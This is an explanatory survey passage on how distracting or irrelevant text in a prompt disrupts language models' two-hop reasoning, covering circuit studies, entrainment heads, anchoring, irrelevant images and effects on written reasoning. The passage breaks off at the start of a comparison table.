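The procedure takes a lot of compute. Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours for 75 circuits, or roughly 10 GPU-hours each, in models of at most 1.4 billion parameters and with prompts of only 21 tokens. The worked example needs 12 circuits for the main comparison and 12 more for the two control sentences, which would take about 240 GPU-hours at the same rate, not counting the second method.

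## How distracting facts change two-hop reasoning

A distractor can be a complete second chain of facts. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, studied what happens when a prompt contains one chain that answers the question and others that don't. One of their six templates produces prompts like this:

> Mira lives in Zorvath. Jonas lives in Tyseria. People in Zorvath speak Thai. People in Tyseria speak Dutch. Therefore, Mira speaks

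The expected chain goes from Mira to Zorvath, the bridge entity, and then to Thai. The distracting chain goes from Jonas through Tyseria to Dutch. Because the places are invented, the model has to take both facts from the prompt, unlike in two-hop questions about facts learned in training. The order of the sentences varies, but the first fact of each chain always comes before the second.

Llama-2-7B usually predicted the right answer when the prompt contained only Mira's chain. Adding one distracting chain cut the probability of the right answer by about half, and the drop was similar across topics such as family relations, geography and biology. In prompts with up to five chains, the model gave the right answer about the same average probability as each wrong end point.

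Guo and colleagues did not compare the distracting chain with neutral filler, so the longer prompt may have contributed to the drop. Prompt length is unlikely to be the main cause, though, because the increase in the wrong end point's probability was about equal to the right end point's remaining probability.

### A mechanism that guesses

To find out what could cause this behaviour, Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. Each prompt had five chains, written as bare pairs of tokens such as "Mira Zorvath" and "Zorvath Thai", followed by the name being asked about. They reassigned the tokens for every prompt, so the model couldn't memorise any facts. Skipping the MLP blocks hardly changed its accuracy, so only the three attention heads need explaining.

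Early in training, the model learned to recognise end points but not to tell which chain the question was about. Guo and colleagues call the first token of each pair the parent and the second the child. A bridge entity is a child in one pair and a parent in another, whereas an end point is only ever a child. The model used this difference in two steps:

1. In the second layer, each child collects information about all the parents before it.
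2. In the third layer, the final token draws equally on all the children. Each child raises its own score and lowers the scores of the parents it has collected.

Suppose every increase and decrease is worth one point. In the two-chain example, the pairs are Mira Zorvath, Jonas Tyseria, Zorvath Thai and Tyseria Dutch, which gives these scores:

| Token | Gain as a child | Loss as an earlier parent | Total |
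|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Jonas | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Zorvath | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Tyseria | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Thai | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Dutch | +1 | 0 | +1 |

Thai and Dutch tie for the highest score. Asking about Jonas instead of Mira would give the same scores, because the calculation never uses the name in the question. If the prompt contained only Mira's chain, Mira would score −2, Zorvath 0 and Thai +1, so the same mechanism would give the right answer.

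Logit lens results support this account. At training step 400, an end point's contribution in the third layer added 7.14 to its own score and −1.55 to the scores of bridge entities that came before it. The effect on bridge entities that came after it was close to zero, so the model was responding to the order of the prompt. By step 2,000, when the model answered almost perfectly, the first two effects had grown to 11.50 and −4.80. A tester who looked only for this pattern could therefore wrongly conclude that the model was still guessing.

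Guo and colleagues are less consistent about the first layer. They describe it as copying each parent into its child throughout training, but their attention maps for step 400 show it spreading attention evenly over all earlier tokens. The model may not need this copying to guess, because parents and children alternate in these prompts and position alone is enough to tell them apart.

### A mechanism that looks up the answer

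Later in training, the model learned to follow the right chain:

1. In the first layer, each child copies its parent. Zorvath now carries "Mira", Tyseria carries "Jonas", Thai carries "Zorvath" and Dutch carries "Tyseria".
2. In the second layer, the name in the question, Mira, finds the child that carries "Mira". This is Zorvath, and the final token copies it.
3. In the third layer, the final token searches again, this time for the child that carries "Zorvath". It finds Thai.

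If the question is about Jonas, the same steps lead to Tyseria and then Dutch. Guo and colleagues call this the sequential query mechanism. It uses one layer for copying and one for each hop, so a question with k hops needs k + 1 layers.

Earlier theoretical work had proposed a different solution that needs fewer layers for long chains. In that solution, the model first copies "Mira" from Zorvath to Thai, then matches the "Mira" in the question directly with Thai. Guo and colleagues found that their model learned the sequential mechanism instead.

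All three mechanisms give Thai when Mira's chain is the only one in the prompt. With two chains, guessing produces a tie, but the other two mechanisms both still give Thai. A researcher could distinguish those two with an interchange test that replaces the final token's copy of Zorvath with Tyseria after the second layer. The answer should change to Dutch under the sequential mechanism but stay Thai under the theoretical alternative, in which the final token doesn't use the bridge entity.

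Guo and colleagues rely mainly on attention maps, the logit lens and the test without MLP blocks. In a model with three attention heads, a map showing the final token attending almost entirely to the right bridge entity is fairly strong evidence. Patching would still be useful for checking that the model's answer depends on what the final token copied.

### Why the change was abrupt

For roughly the first 400 training steps, the model slowly learned to divide its probability among the five end points. Around step 800, it suddenly began to predict the right one, and its accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

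The change was probably abrupt because each part of the lookup is useful only if the others already work. Finding the bridge entity doesn't help if the model can't then find the answer, and neither search works without the copies made in the first layer. Guo and colleagues reduced the mechanism to three adjustable numbers: α for copying, β for finding the bridge entity and γ for finding the answer. They used the function

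f(u, M) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + M)

which gives the share of attention that an item with score u receives when M other items have a score of zero. The strengths of the three steps are then

w₁ = f(α, N), w₂ = f(βw₁, 2N), w₃ = f(γw₁w₂, 2N)

and the training loss is −log f(30w₃, V). N depends on the length of the prompt, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

The last step multiplies γ by both w₁ and w₂. With N at 23, the prompt length in the experiment, and all three parameters starting at zero, w₁ is about 0.04 and w₂ about 0.02. Their product is about 0.0009, so increasing γ by 1 barely changes the score of the correct end point. Once w₁ and w₂ reach 0.9, the same increase has about 900 times the effect. Training therefore makes little progress for a long time and then speeds up sharply.

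When Guo and colleagues trained the three-parameter model, its loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then fell suddenly as all three parameters rose together. The transformer, by contrast, had improved gradually during its first 400 steps. Guo and colleagues conclude that the guessing mechanism caused this early improvement and the sequential mechanism caused the later jump.

The simulation supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. It shows that the sequential mechanism is enough to produce a sudden jump. It also suggests that something else produced the early improvement, but it doesn't show that the guessing mechanism was the cause, because it leaves that mechanism out. A more direct test would intervene in the transformer itself, for example by stopping the final token from attending to bridge entities in the second layer during training and checking whether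 the jump disappears.

The experiment describes two routes that agree when a prompt contains one chain but differ when it contains two. It doesn't show a trained model changing its route when someone adds a distractor, because the small model's route changed during training and every prompt contained five chains.

### What this says about Llama

Guo and colleagues reasoned that if Llama-2-7B was still guessing, a little training might teach it the lookup, which should then work with any number of chains. They fine-tuned the model on 1,000 prompts, each with one relevant chain and one distracting chain. The fine-tuned model assigned the right answer a high probability even in prompts with five chains.

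This was a successful prediction, and it rules out a rule that works only with two chains. But the evidence about Llama comes from its outputs:

| Claim | Three-layer transformer | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Divides probability evenly among end points | Measured early in training | Measured on average, before fine-tuning |
| Uses the guessing mechanism | Supported by attention maps and the logit lens | Inferred from the even division |
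| Uses the sequential mechanism | Supported by attention maps | Inferred from success with up to five chains after fine-tuning |
| Switches abruptly | Measured | Predicted, but tested only before and after fine-tuning |

The even division has other possible explanations. Suppose Llama always chose the end point mentioned last. Since the order of the chains is random, it would be right half the time with two chains and a fifth of the time with five. The average probabilities would look like even guessing, even though the model gave one end point a high probability on every prompt. Attention heads that copy words from irrelevant text could also raise the score of the wrong end point. Reporting the probabilities for each prompt, sorted by the order of the chains, would help distinguish these explanations.

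It is also unclear whether the distractor changed Llama's route or only exposed a weakness in it. Llama may answer without using the name in the question even when the prompt has one chain. In that case, its route stays the same, and adding a second chain makes the answer unreliable. But Llama might instead find Mira's facts in the short prompt and fail to find them in the longer one. A simple behavioural test is to keep only Mira's chain and ask what language Jonas speaks. If Llama gives Thai the same probability as it did when asked about Mira, it probably isn't using the name.

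The result after fine-tuning is ambiguous too. Llama's success doesn't show that it looks up the bridge entity first, because the theoretical alternative would also work with five chains. Fine-tuning also might have strengthened a lookup that was already present but too weak to determine the answer, rather than teaching Llama a new mechanism.

Guo and colleagues also tested the outputs of three other base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-7B. With one distracting chain, all three behaved much like Llama-2-7B. With more distracting chains, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B favoured the right answer more, while OLMo-7B favoured it less. Guo and colleagues suggest that the first two, the stronger models, are close to the abrupt change seen in the small transformer. This is plausible, but outputs from one point in a model's training can't show how close it is to a sudden change.

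### One model that uses both routes

There is better evidence that two routes coexist in another small model. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on short programs. Each program had 16 lines such as "k=2", "j=k" and "w=j", followed by a query for one variable's value. To answer, the model had to follow a chain of up to four assignments and ignore the irrelevant ones.

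The model learned in three phases. At first it learned only to answer with a number, and its accuracy was about 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56% when the model learned to give the number on the first line or sometimes the second. This often worked because longer chains tended to start near the top of the program. Finally, the model learned to follow the chains, and accuracy rose above 99.9%.

Wu and colleagues, unlike Guo and colleagues, traced the routes with interchange tests. In these tests, the donor program had a different number at the start of the relevant chain.

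The fully trained model used different routes for different programs. When the answer to a question with two or more steps was on the first line, the model moved the number straight to the end of the prompt in an early layer, skipping the chain. In most other programs, it moved the number along the chain one assignment at a time through the middle layers. The first-line shortcut remained active throughout training, with patching success above 80%, while the second-line shortcut faded. The model overrode the first-line shortcut only when that shortcut would have given the wrong answer.

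The model was nearly always right on both kinds of program, which suggests that irrelevant text could change how it reaches an answer without changing the answer. For example, moving an irrelevant assignment to the first line would push the relevant number down, and the model would presumably have to follow the chain instead of using the shortcut. Wu and colleagues compared groups of programs rather than matched pairs like this, so the prediction still needs a direct test. It also concerns a model trained only on these programs.

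### Larger training runs and background text

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether ordinary pretraining teaches two-hop reasoning. He trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of web text, some of it rewritten by language models. Some of the models were standard transformers, and others used a fixed-size memory instead of attention.

The two-hop task gives three people's birth years, pairs each of them with a new person born in the same year, and asks when one of the new people was born. A model that picks one of the three years at random scores 33.3%. Even the version without background text has two distracting chains, so there is no distractor-free score for comparison.

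Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did clearly better than chance, at about 50%. A model could get that score by following the link on only 25% of the questions and guessing on the rest, or by ruling out one wrong year and guessing between the other two.

Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu spread 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text between the statements. The same amount of text hardly affected simple recall. When the prompt stated five people's birth years and asked for one of them, transformers of every size scored at least 99.5%. The larger models could still find a stated year among the unrelated text, so their difficulty was probably in connecting two facts. Other wordings and attributes, such as cities, gave similar results.

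In Allen-Zhu's experiment, unlike the one by Guo and colleagues, the birth years come before the links, so the second fact of each chain appears first. The background text is also closer to neutral filler than to a distractor, since it doesn't offer another chain. Allen-Zhu measured only accuracy, so we don't know whether the background text weakened the lookup or made the models fall back on guessing.

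These were base models without later training in reasoning, which limits how far the result applies to current assistants. An earlier test by Balesni and colleagues doesn't settle the question either. Models had to combine two invented facts from a prompt that also contained distractors. The reported accuracy was above zero, but so would be the accuracy of a model that guessed among the possible final answers.

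### Results on newer models

Newer models still make mistakes on some questions with distracting chains. In *CRiT-QA* (2026), each question has as many distracting chains as hops, from two to four. From two-hop to four-hop questions, the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 52.8 to 36.5 for GPT-4o, from 52.8 to 36.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 28.9 to 10.2 for the much smaller Llama-3-8B. Because the number of hops and the number of distractors rise together, these scores can't show how much of the decline the distractors caused.

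*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) uses a benchmark that separates the effect of the added documents' topic from the effect of their number. It placed distracting documents between the two documents that a model needed. Accuracy fell, and it fell further when the distractors were on a similar topic than when they were random. This analysis covered only a selected group of questions, but it suggests that the distractors' content matters as well as the distance they add between the needed documents.

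The most recent results are much better on short chains. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents built on models from six labs. All six answered every two-hop question correctly in the ordinary condition and scored between 91.7% and 100% when the evidence was buried. Longer chains were harder. Anthropic's Fable scored 71.4% on five-hop questions with buried evidence. Each hop count is the number of steps a question was designed to require, and some questions may need fewer.

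The near-perfect two-hop scores make it unlikely that current agents guess among end points as Llama-2-7B seemed to. But an agent can search for one fact, write it down and then search for the next, whereas Llama had to answer in a single step. An agent could therefore succeed even if the underlying model still guessed when it had to answer immediately. Researchers could test whether the lookup now happens inside the model by repeating the one-chain and two-chain comparison on a newer open model, with written reasoning switched off and interchange tests at the bridge entity.

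## Finding the components through which irrelevant text interferes

Suppose adding "Jonas once visited Peru" to a prompt reduces how far a model scores Nairobi above Lima. The distractor may have disrupted the components that produce Nairobi, or those components may work as well as before while others raise the score for Lima. Tracing how the distractor's influence reaches the answer can help tell which happened.

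### Damaged route or competing signal

These invented scores show why the difference is easy to miss:

| | Nairobi | Lima | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the distractor | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| With the distractor, competing signal | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| With the distractor, damaged route | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The logit difference between Nairobi and Lima falls from 5 to 1 with either the competing signal or the damaged route, so it doesn't distinguish them. Nairobi's probability barely distinguishes them either. If Nairobi, Lima and Oslo are the only candidates, it is 73% with the competing signal and 71% with the damaged route. It is better to compare the Nairobi and Lima logits separately with the logit of a city that the prompt doesn't mention, here Oslo. The comparison is necessary because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

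A strong enough competing signal could change the answer to "Lima" even if the computation that produces "Nairobi" stayed the same. A developer would want to weaken the signal in that case, but would need to repair the computation if it were damaged.

### Any word in the prompt becomes more likely

*Llama See, Llama Do* describes a general source of competing signals, which it calls contextual entrainment: a model gives a higher score to tokens that have already appeared in the prompt, whether or not they are relevant. The experiments covered GPT-2 XL and four Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 15 kinds of fact. For example, the context added to the question "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are" could be a related fact ("On the inside, bananas are white"), a fact of another kind ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa") or a single random word ("Promotion").

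The table shows average scores for Llama-3.1-8B before and after adding the context. The distracting token is the one the context makes available, such as "white", "Ottawa" or "Promotion".

| Added context | Correct token | Distracting token | Probability of distracting token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related fact | 16.72 → 17.47 | 8.94 → 13.02 | 0.5% → 3% |
| Fact of another kind | 16.68 → 15.45 | 3.05 → 7.96 | 0.01% → 0.25% |
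| Random word | 16.69 → 15.52 | 3.19 → 7.19 | 0.03% → 0.35% |

All five models became more likely to predict the distracting token. This effect, called entrainment, doesn't depend on the word's meaning, since it occurred even with a random word. It also differs from what induction heads do, which is to predict "B" after a second "A" when "A B" appeared earlier, because entrainment needs no repeated "A". Entrainment may have contributed to the apparent random guessing between chains in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

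With a related fact, the correct token's score rose along with the distracting token's, so the pattern looks like a competing signal. The other two contexts lowered the correct token's score by about 1.2 points and its probability by 3 to 5 percentage points, while the distracting token's probability rose by less than half a percentage point. Most of the lost probability must therefore have gone to other tokens, so the boost to the distracting token explains little of the average harm. Some of that harm may come from adding any text, because the study compared each context with no context.

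False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. Before a question about Greece's continent, "Japan is in Africa" raised the score for "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the score for "Asia". The false statement is still a distractor, because it doesn't contradict anything the question depends on. The model's stored knowledge therefore affects the size of the boost, but the study did not establish why. One possibility is that surprising words in training text often help predict what comes next, so models learn to give them more weight. Researchers could test this with true but obscure facts, which should have a similarly strong effect if surprise is the cause.

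### Searching for the responsible heads

The study then looked for the attention heads behind this effect in Llama-3.1-8B. It gave each of the model's 1,024 heads an on–off switch, where "off" sets the head's output to zero. There are far too many combinations to try, so it used gradient descent, which improves a setting through many small adjustments. A switch has no in-between positions to adjust, so the method gives each head an adjustable number and adds random noise to decide whether the head is on or off. The model runs with a strict on–off choice, but the method treats the switch as a smooth dial when it calculates the next adjustment. It minimises

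loss = (score of distracting token − score of correct token) + λ × (average probability of selecting a head)

The second term keeps the selection small. The study ran a separate search for each kind of fact and measured the results on held-out examples.

For capital cities, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total:

| | Correct token | Distracting token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads on, no distractor | 19.51 | 8.75 | 10.76 |
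| All heads on, distractor | 20.68 | 12.99 | 7.69 |
| 36 heads off, no distractor | 19.49 | 7.87 | 11.62 |
| 36 heads off, distractor | 21.21 | 8.01 | 13.20 |

The distractor normally raised the distracting token's score by 4.24 points, but by only 0.14 with the heads turned off. The correct token's score rose in both cases. For capitals, these results fit a competing signal much better than damage to the route that produces the correct answer. The correct token had an average rank of 1.00 in all four conditions, so the distractor never changed the model's top choice, and measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the interference.

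With the heads off, the difference was larger than in the unmodified model without a distractor (13.20 against 10.76). This could happen because the search rewarded any increase in the difference, even beyond what was needed to undo the distractor's effect.

Searches for other kinds of fact selected between 30 and 110 heads. Switching off the 36 capital-city heads had small average effects on other abilities. Accuracy on ten MMLU subjects fell from 56.3% to 55.5%, and scores on spelling and translation tasks fell by up to 3 points. Some individual results changed much more. The share of correct top answers fell from 72.0% to 54.5% for a landmark's country and rose from 37.0% to 60.3% for a country's language. According to the study, such top-answer scores are unstable because some questions have several good answers.

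The search for heads was only moderately repeatable. Five more searches for capitals found between 60 and 96 heads, and pairs of these sets overlapped by 0.32 to 0.55, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 by chance. Because repeated searches for capitals varied this much, finding different heads for currencies and capitals is weak evidence that each kind of fact has its own entrainment heads.

### Whether the heads generalise

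A transfer test in *Llama See, Llama Do* gives better evidence. On questions about a country's largest city, switching off the capital-city heads worked almost as well as switching off the dedicated heads. It worked much less well on questions about company headquarters, where it raised the difference from 3.94 to 6.81, while switching off the dedicated heads raised it to 14.68.

*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* examined this more thoroughly in October 2026, using 19 relations and prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". It kept only cases where the distractor lowered the correct answer's lead by at least 0.5 points. Recovery is the gain from switching heads off divided by the loss the distractor caused. Each row of the table refers to 80 heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

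| How the study chose the heads | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Search over all relations together | 1.46 |
| Search over the tested relation only | 1.40 |
| Search over similar relations | 1.31 |
| Heads that single-relation searches rarely found | 0.08 |
| Random | −0.09 |

On average, 33 of the 80 heads from the combined search also appeared in a given single-relation set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. The study also reports that 75 of the 80 appeared in at least one single-relation set, but this is weaker evidence of overlap because, with 19 sets of 80 heads, about 63 would do so by chance.

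The effect still depended on the relation. Heads found by searching on a single relation improved the correct answer's lead by 4.72 points on that relation, 3.16 on similar relations and 2.80 on dissimilar ones. The heads probably generalise only in part, with each search finding some heads that matter across relations and others that matter more for its own. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results.

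*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) had reported shared attention heads in June. Liu and Chu measured how much a context sentence such as "Paris is part of France." raises the probability of that whole sentence as the answer to "Which country is Tokyo in?". All seven model families they tested, 26 models in total, showed the effect. On opinion questions, it weakened only slightly with size in the Qwen3 family, from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion.

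In six of the models, they compared heads specific to one relation with shared heads, which at least half of the relation-specific searches had selected. The shared heads made up 2% to 4% of the total. The table gives averages over the six models, with true statements as context. The entrainment score is the average increase in log-probability per token, so a score of 2.02 means tokens became about 7.5 times as likely on average.

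| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random | 2.01 | 4.1 points lower | 1.8 points lower |
| Relation-specific | 0.05 | 6.8 points lower | 1.4 points higher |
| Shared | 1.11 | 2.3 points lower | 3.8 points higher |

The context reduced accuracy by 16.8 points. Switching off the relation-specific heads almost eliminated entrainment, yet accuracy with context rose by only 1.4 points. Accuracy without context also fell, so damage to the model's other abilities probably hid some of the benefit. Even so, copying the context sentence probably did not cause most of the errors.

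Liu and Chu score each token in a sentence after giving the model the sentence's earlier tokens, so induction heads could raise the score by continuing the repeated sequence. A high sentence-level entrainment score therefore doesn't show that every word would have become more likely by itself.

### Irrelevant numbers

A number in the prompt can also pull an estimate towards it, an effect called anchoring. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, studied it with 100 factual questions, each with nine numerical options. Before each question, they added a sentence about a slot machine that showed a low or a high number. For one question, the right answer was 27 days, the low number was 15 and the high number was 49. The control prompt replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same token length, so prompt length can't explain the results.

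Irrelevant numbers shifted the answers of all four models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average estimate moved towards low numbers by 14% of the range of options and towards high ones by 20%. In Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version, it moved by 2% to 6% of the range.

Owusu and colleagues then ranked components and connections by how much they seemed to carry this influence. To test a ranking, they ran the control prompt, kept the activations of the top-ranked parts, and replaced the rest with activations from the run with the number. If the top-ranked parts carry the influence, the model should behave almost as if the number were absent. They repeated this for circuits of different sizes and combined the results into one score, where 1 means full recovery even with very small circuits. Connections ranked with EAP-IG scored 0.92 to 0.97, while whole components ranked with the equivalent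 method scored 0.60 to 0.71, partly because they are coarser units.

Circuits for low and high numbers were nearly the same within each model. The circuits of base and instruction-tuned versions matched less well when the researchers kept only a few connections. The important connections also started in earlier layers of Llama than of Qwen. A repair that works in one model may therefore fail in another, as one did in Han and colleagues' patching experiments.

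Entrainment may be part of the explanation, since appearing in the prompt may boost the irrelevant number. But the model answers with a letter, so a later step must also link the number to the option that contains it. The experiment doesn't show whether the number also disrupts the computation of the correct answer, because the main measure is the difference in score between the correct option and the option with the irrelevant number.

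A model's confidence also affects how easily irrelevant text changes its answer. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) found that a confidently wrong model can resist an irrelevant number, while an unconfident model can be susceptible even when it is accurate. A weak competing signal would have this effect because it can overturn a small lead for the model's preferred answer but not a large one. Limited damage to the route would have the same effect.

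### Irrelevant images

Vision-language models turn images into tokens and process them together with the text. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) gave three such models 9,052 questions, each about one image, and added up to five irrelevant images. Adding five lowered average accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. Black images of the same size, which work like neutral filler, lowered it by 3.2 points, so the content of the irrelevant images accounted for about three quarters of the loss.

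Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B which image was relevant recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points it had lost, so the model wasn't just using the wrong image. To trace the interference, Huynh and colleagues blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens in the model's layers 9 to 17. They tested 2,323 questions that the model got wrong only when five irrelevant images were added, and 4,118 that it answered correctly with or without them.

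| Flow of information blocked | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers damaged |
|---|---|---|
| From irrelevant images to all other tokens | 56% | 5% |
| From irrelevant images to text tokens | 47% | 5% |
| From irrelevant images to the final token only | 3% | 2% |
| From all earlier tokens to each image | 10% | 57% |

Much of the interference therefore reaches the final token through the question's text. In the middle layers, tokens in the question pick up information from irrelevant images, and that information then passes to the final token. Blocking only the direct connection from the images to the final token would have missed almost all of the interference.

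Irrelevant images probably interfere both by adding their own content and by leaving less attention for the relevant image. With one irrelevant image, the relevant image received 57% to 66% of the attention that question tokens directed at images, depending on the benchmark. With five, it received 23% to 39%. Blocking the irrelevant images removes their content and also frees attention for other tokens, including those of the relevant image, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

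Training can reduce the interference. Huynh and colleagues fine-tuned the model to give similar answer probabilities with and without irrelevant images. Their strictest measure counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly for every order of the options. With five irrelevant images, accuracy on this measure rose from 51.4% to 67.0%. Ordinary training on the same examples raised it to 64.1%, so most of the gain came from training on examples with irrelevant images. Both kinds of training shifted the question tokens' attention towards the relevant image.

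### Extra words and attribution graphs

An attribution graph, like the one Lindsey and colleagues made for the Dallas question, maps how a model reached its output on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, internal features and possible outputs, and each connection estimates how much one node contributed to another.

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, used attribution graphs to study the effect of adding one word to the end of a question. The word could be polite ("please"), random ("banana") or toxic. They tested seven models on 900 questions and allowed only one token for the answer. Random words lowered the accuracy of all seven models, though the drop was not statistically significant for Llama-3.2-1B. Accuracy fell from 64.7% to 60.3% for GPT-5-nano and from 59.1% to 45.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the models could answer freely, the effects were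 smaller and mostly not significant, so the large drops may come mainly from requiring the models to answer immediately in one token.

For the internal analysis, the researchers built graphs for three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They called the quarter of features whose activation varied least across the added words "core", and the quarter that varied most "variant". On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the average feature changed as follows:

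| Added word | Core activation | Core influence on answer | Variant activation | Variant influence on answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 3.40 | 0.051 | 0.86 |
| Polite | 0.168 | 2.48 | 0.106 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.190 | 2.52 | 0.130 | 1.32 |
| Highly toxic | 0.172 | 2.58 | 0.134 | 1.46 |

Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that extra words may redirect computation from stable reasoning to features that respond to wording. The evidence for this is weak. Variant features are defined as those whose activation changes most, so a large change in their activation is almost guaranteed. Their influence on the answer is a fairer test because it wasn't used to select them. Averaged over the three question sets, influence changed by 49% for variant features, 45% for randomly chosen ones and 40% for core ones. The decline in core features was significant only for moderately and highly toxic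 words, and even then the standardised effects were tiny. A feature's stable activation also doesn't show that it carries out reasoning.

The graphs show that the extra words activate their own features. For example, "banana" strongly activated a banana feature. This supports the idea that the extra words add a signal, but the researchers did not switch those features off to check whether they caused the errors. They also caution against treating the graphs as definitive causal explanations.

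### How much switching off a component proves

In the entrainment, anchoring and image studies, intervening on a limited set of heads, connections or layers removed much of the distractor's effect. The best evidence that distractors add a competing signal comes from the capital-city prompts, because the correct answer's score rose along with the distracting one's. The image study suggests that distractors can also weaken the route that produces the correct answer. The anchoring and attribution-graph studies don't show which of these happens.

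Switching off heads shows that the interference depends on them, especially when switching off the same number of random heads has no such effect, but not what the heads do. Part of the effect may come from putting the model in an unnatural state. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* used a gentler test in 100 cases, replacing the shared heads' outputs at the final token with their outputs from the distractor-free run. This recovered 60% of the correct answer's lost lead, far less than the 146% from switching the heads off. The replacement lowered the distracting answer's score and raised the correct answer's, so the distractor may also have partly suppressed the correct answer.

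Switching heads off can also help when there is no distractor. In the same study, it increased the correct answer's lead by 4.9 points with a distractor and by about 1 point without one, so only 3.9 points of the gain are specific to the distractor. This is close to the 3.86 points that the distractor took off the lead on average, so a recovery ratio above 1 doesn't mean that the heads did more than carry the interference.

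These results may not carry over to the Mira question. The entrainment studies mostly used facts that the model learned in training, so it could find the answer without using anything from the added context. In the Mira question, "Kenya" appears only in the prompt, and the heads that copy Lima or Peru from irrelevant text may also retrieve Kenya, so switching them off could break the expected route. In the October study, switching off the shared heads lowered top-ten accuracy from 66.9% to 61.0% on tasks that required the model to learn new pairings from the prompt, which hints at this problem.

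None of these studies ran an interchange test on an intermediate step of the route. For the Mira question, a researcher could compare the Jonas prompt with the filler prompt in three ways:

| Measurement | Competing signal only | Damaged route |
|---|---|---|
| Nairobi's score relative to cities that the prompt doesn't mention | Same as with filler | Lower than with filler |
| Change in the Nairobi–Tokyo difference after replacing Kenya with Japan | Same as with filler | Smaller than with filler |
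| Effect of blocking attention to the sentence about Jonas | Lima's score falls and Nairobi's stays the same | Nairobi's score recovers |

The second measurement needs to be repeated across layers and positions. Even then, a smaller change could mean that the model is reasoning in a different but valid way, rather than that its reasoning is damaged. The third should include a control that blocks the same number of filler tokens, because blocking any sentence frees attention for the rest of the prompt.

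## Testing models that write out their reasoning

When a model writes intermediate steps before it answers, it does part of its reasoning in that text, which researchers call a chain of thought. For example, a model that has written "Mira lives in Kenya" can find the country's capital without looking up where Mira lives again.

A distractor can therefore interfere while the model writes its reasoning, while it turns that reasoning into an answer, or at both stages. The distractor also makes runs with and without it hard to compare, because the model may write "Jonas is irrelevant here", and after that the tokens of the two texts no longer line up. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so even two runs on the same prompt soon differ in wording. Estimating the noise floor therefore requires several samples of each prompt.

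### How irrelevant text changes the written reasoning

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five models the same problems with and without irrelevant context. In one condition, a long extract from Shakespeare's plays came before the problem. In another, the model had already solved an unrelated problem in the same conversation. The table shows some of the results on 400 olympiad maths problems (IMOAnswerBench) and on GPQA science questions.

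| Model and problems | Added context | Accuracy (without / with) | Reasoning tokens (without / with) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, maths | Shakespeare | 73.8% / 64.0% | 24,180 / 11,876 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, maths | Shakespeare | 74.5% / 67.8% | 28,771 / 16,415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, science | Shakespeare | 89.6% / 89.6% | 12,927 / 10,922 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, science | Earlier problem | 89.6% / 88.7% | 12,927 / 3,334 |

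In the last row, the model wrote 74% less but lost only 0.9 points of accuracy, so the change would barely have shown up in an accuracy score. The Shakespeare text is closer to neutral filler than to a distractor like Jonas, and whether a model writes more or less seems to depend on the added text. Lee and colleagues found that models wrote more when the distractor resembled the question.

Most of the lost text was checking that came after the first candidate answer. In Qwen3-32B's reasoning on a set of maths problems, the part before that answer was 12.4% shorter when Shakespeare was added, and the part after it was 36.1% shorter. The model may therefore have reached its first answer in much the same way but checked it less. Rodionov and colleagues read the reasoning and found only brief remarks dismissing the irrelevant text, so a search for signs of confusion about Shakespeare would not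 have revealed the problem.

The shorter reasoning could have led the model to stop early, regardless of the prompt. To test the prompt's effect separately, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning the model had written with added context, cut off the last 64 tokens, and let the model continue from the same text with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. The model finished reasoning within 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no Shakespeare, 26% with 128 tokens of it, and 46% with 16,000. The word "Wait" appeared in 11% of the continuations without Shakespeare and 5% of those with the most.

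The irrelevant text therefore affects the model even when the written reasoning is identical. The size of the effect is less certain, because every piece of reasoning came from a run that included added context and ended within the next 64 tokens. That selection favours stopping when the context is present. Repeating the test with reasoning written without added context would show how much the selection affects the result.

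### Three ways to compare the routes

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
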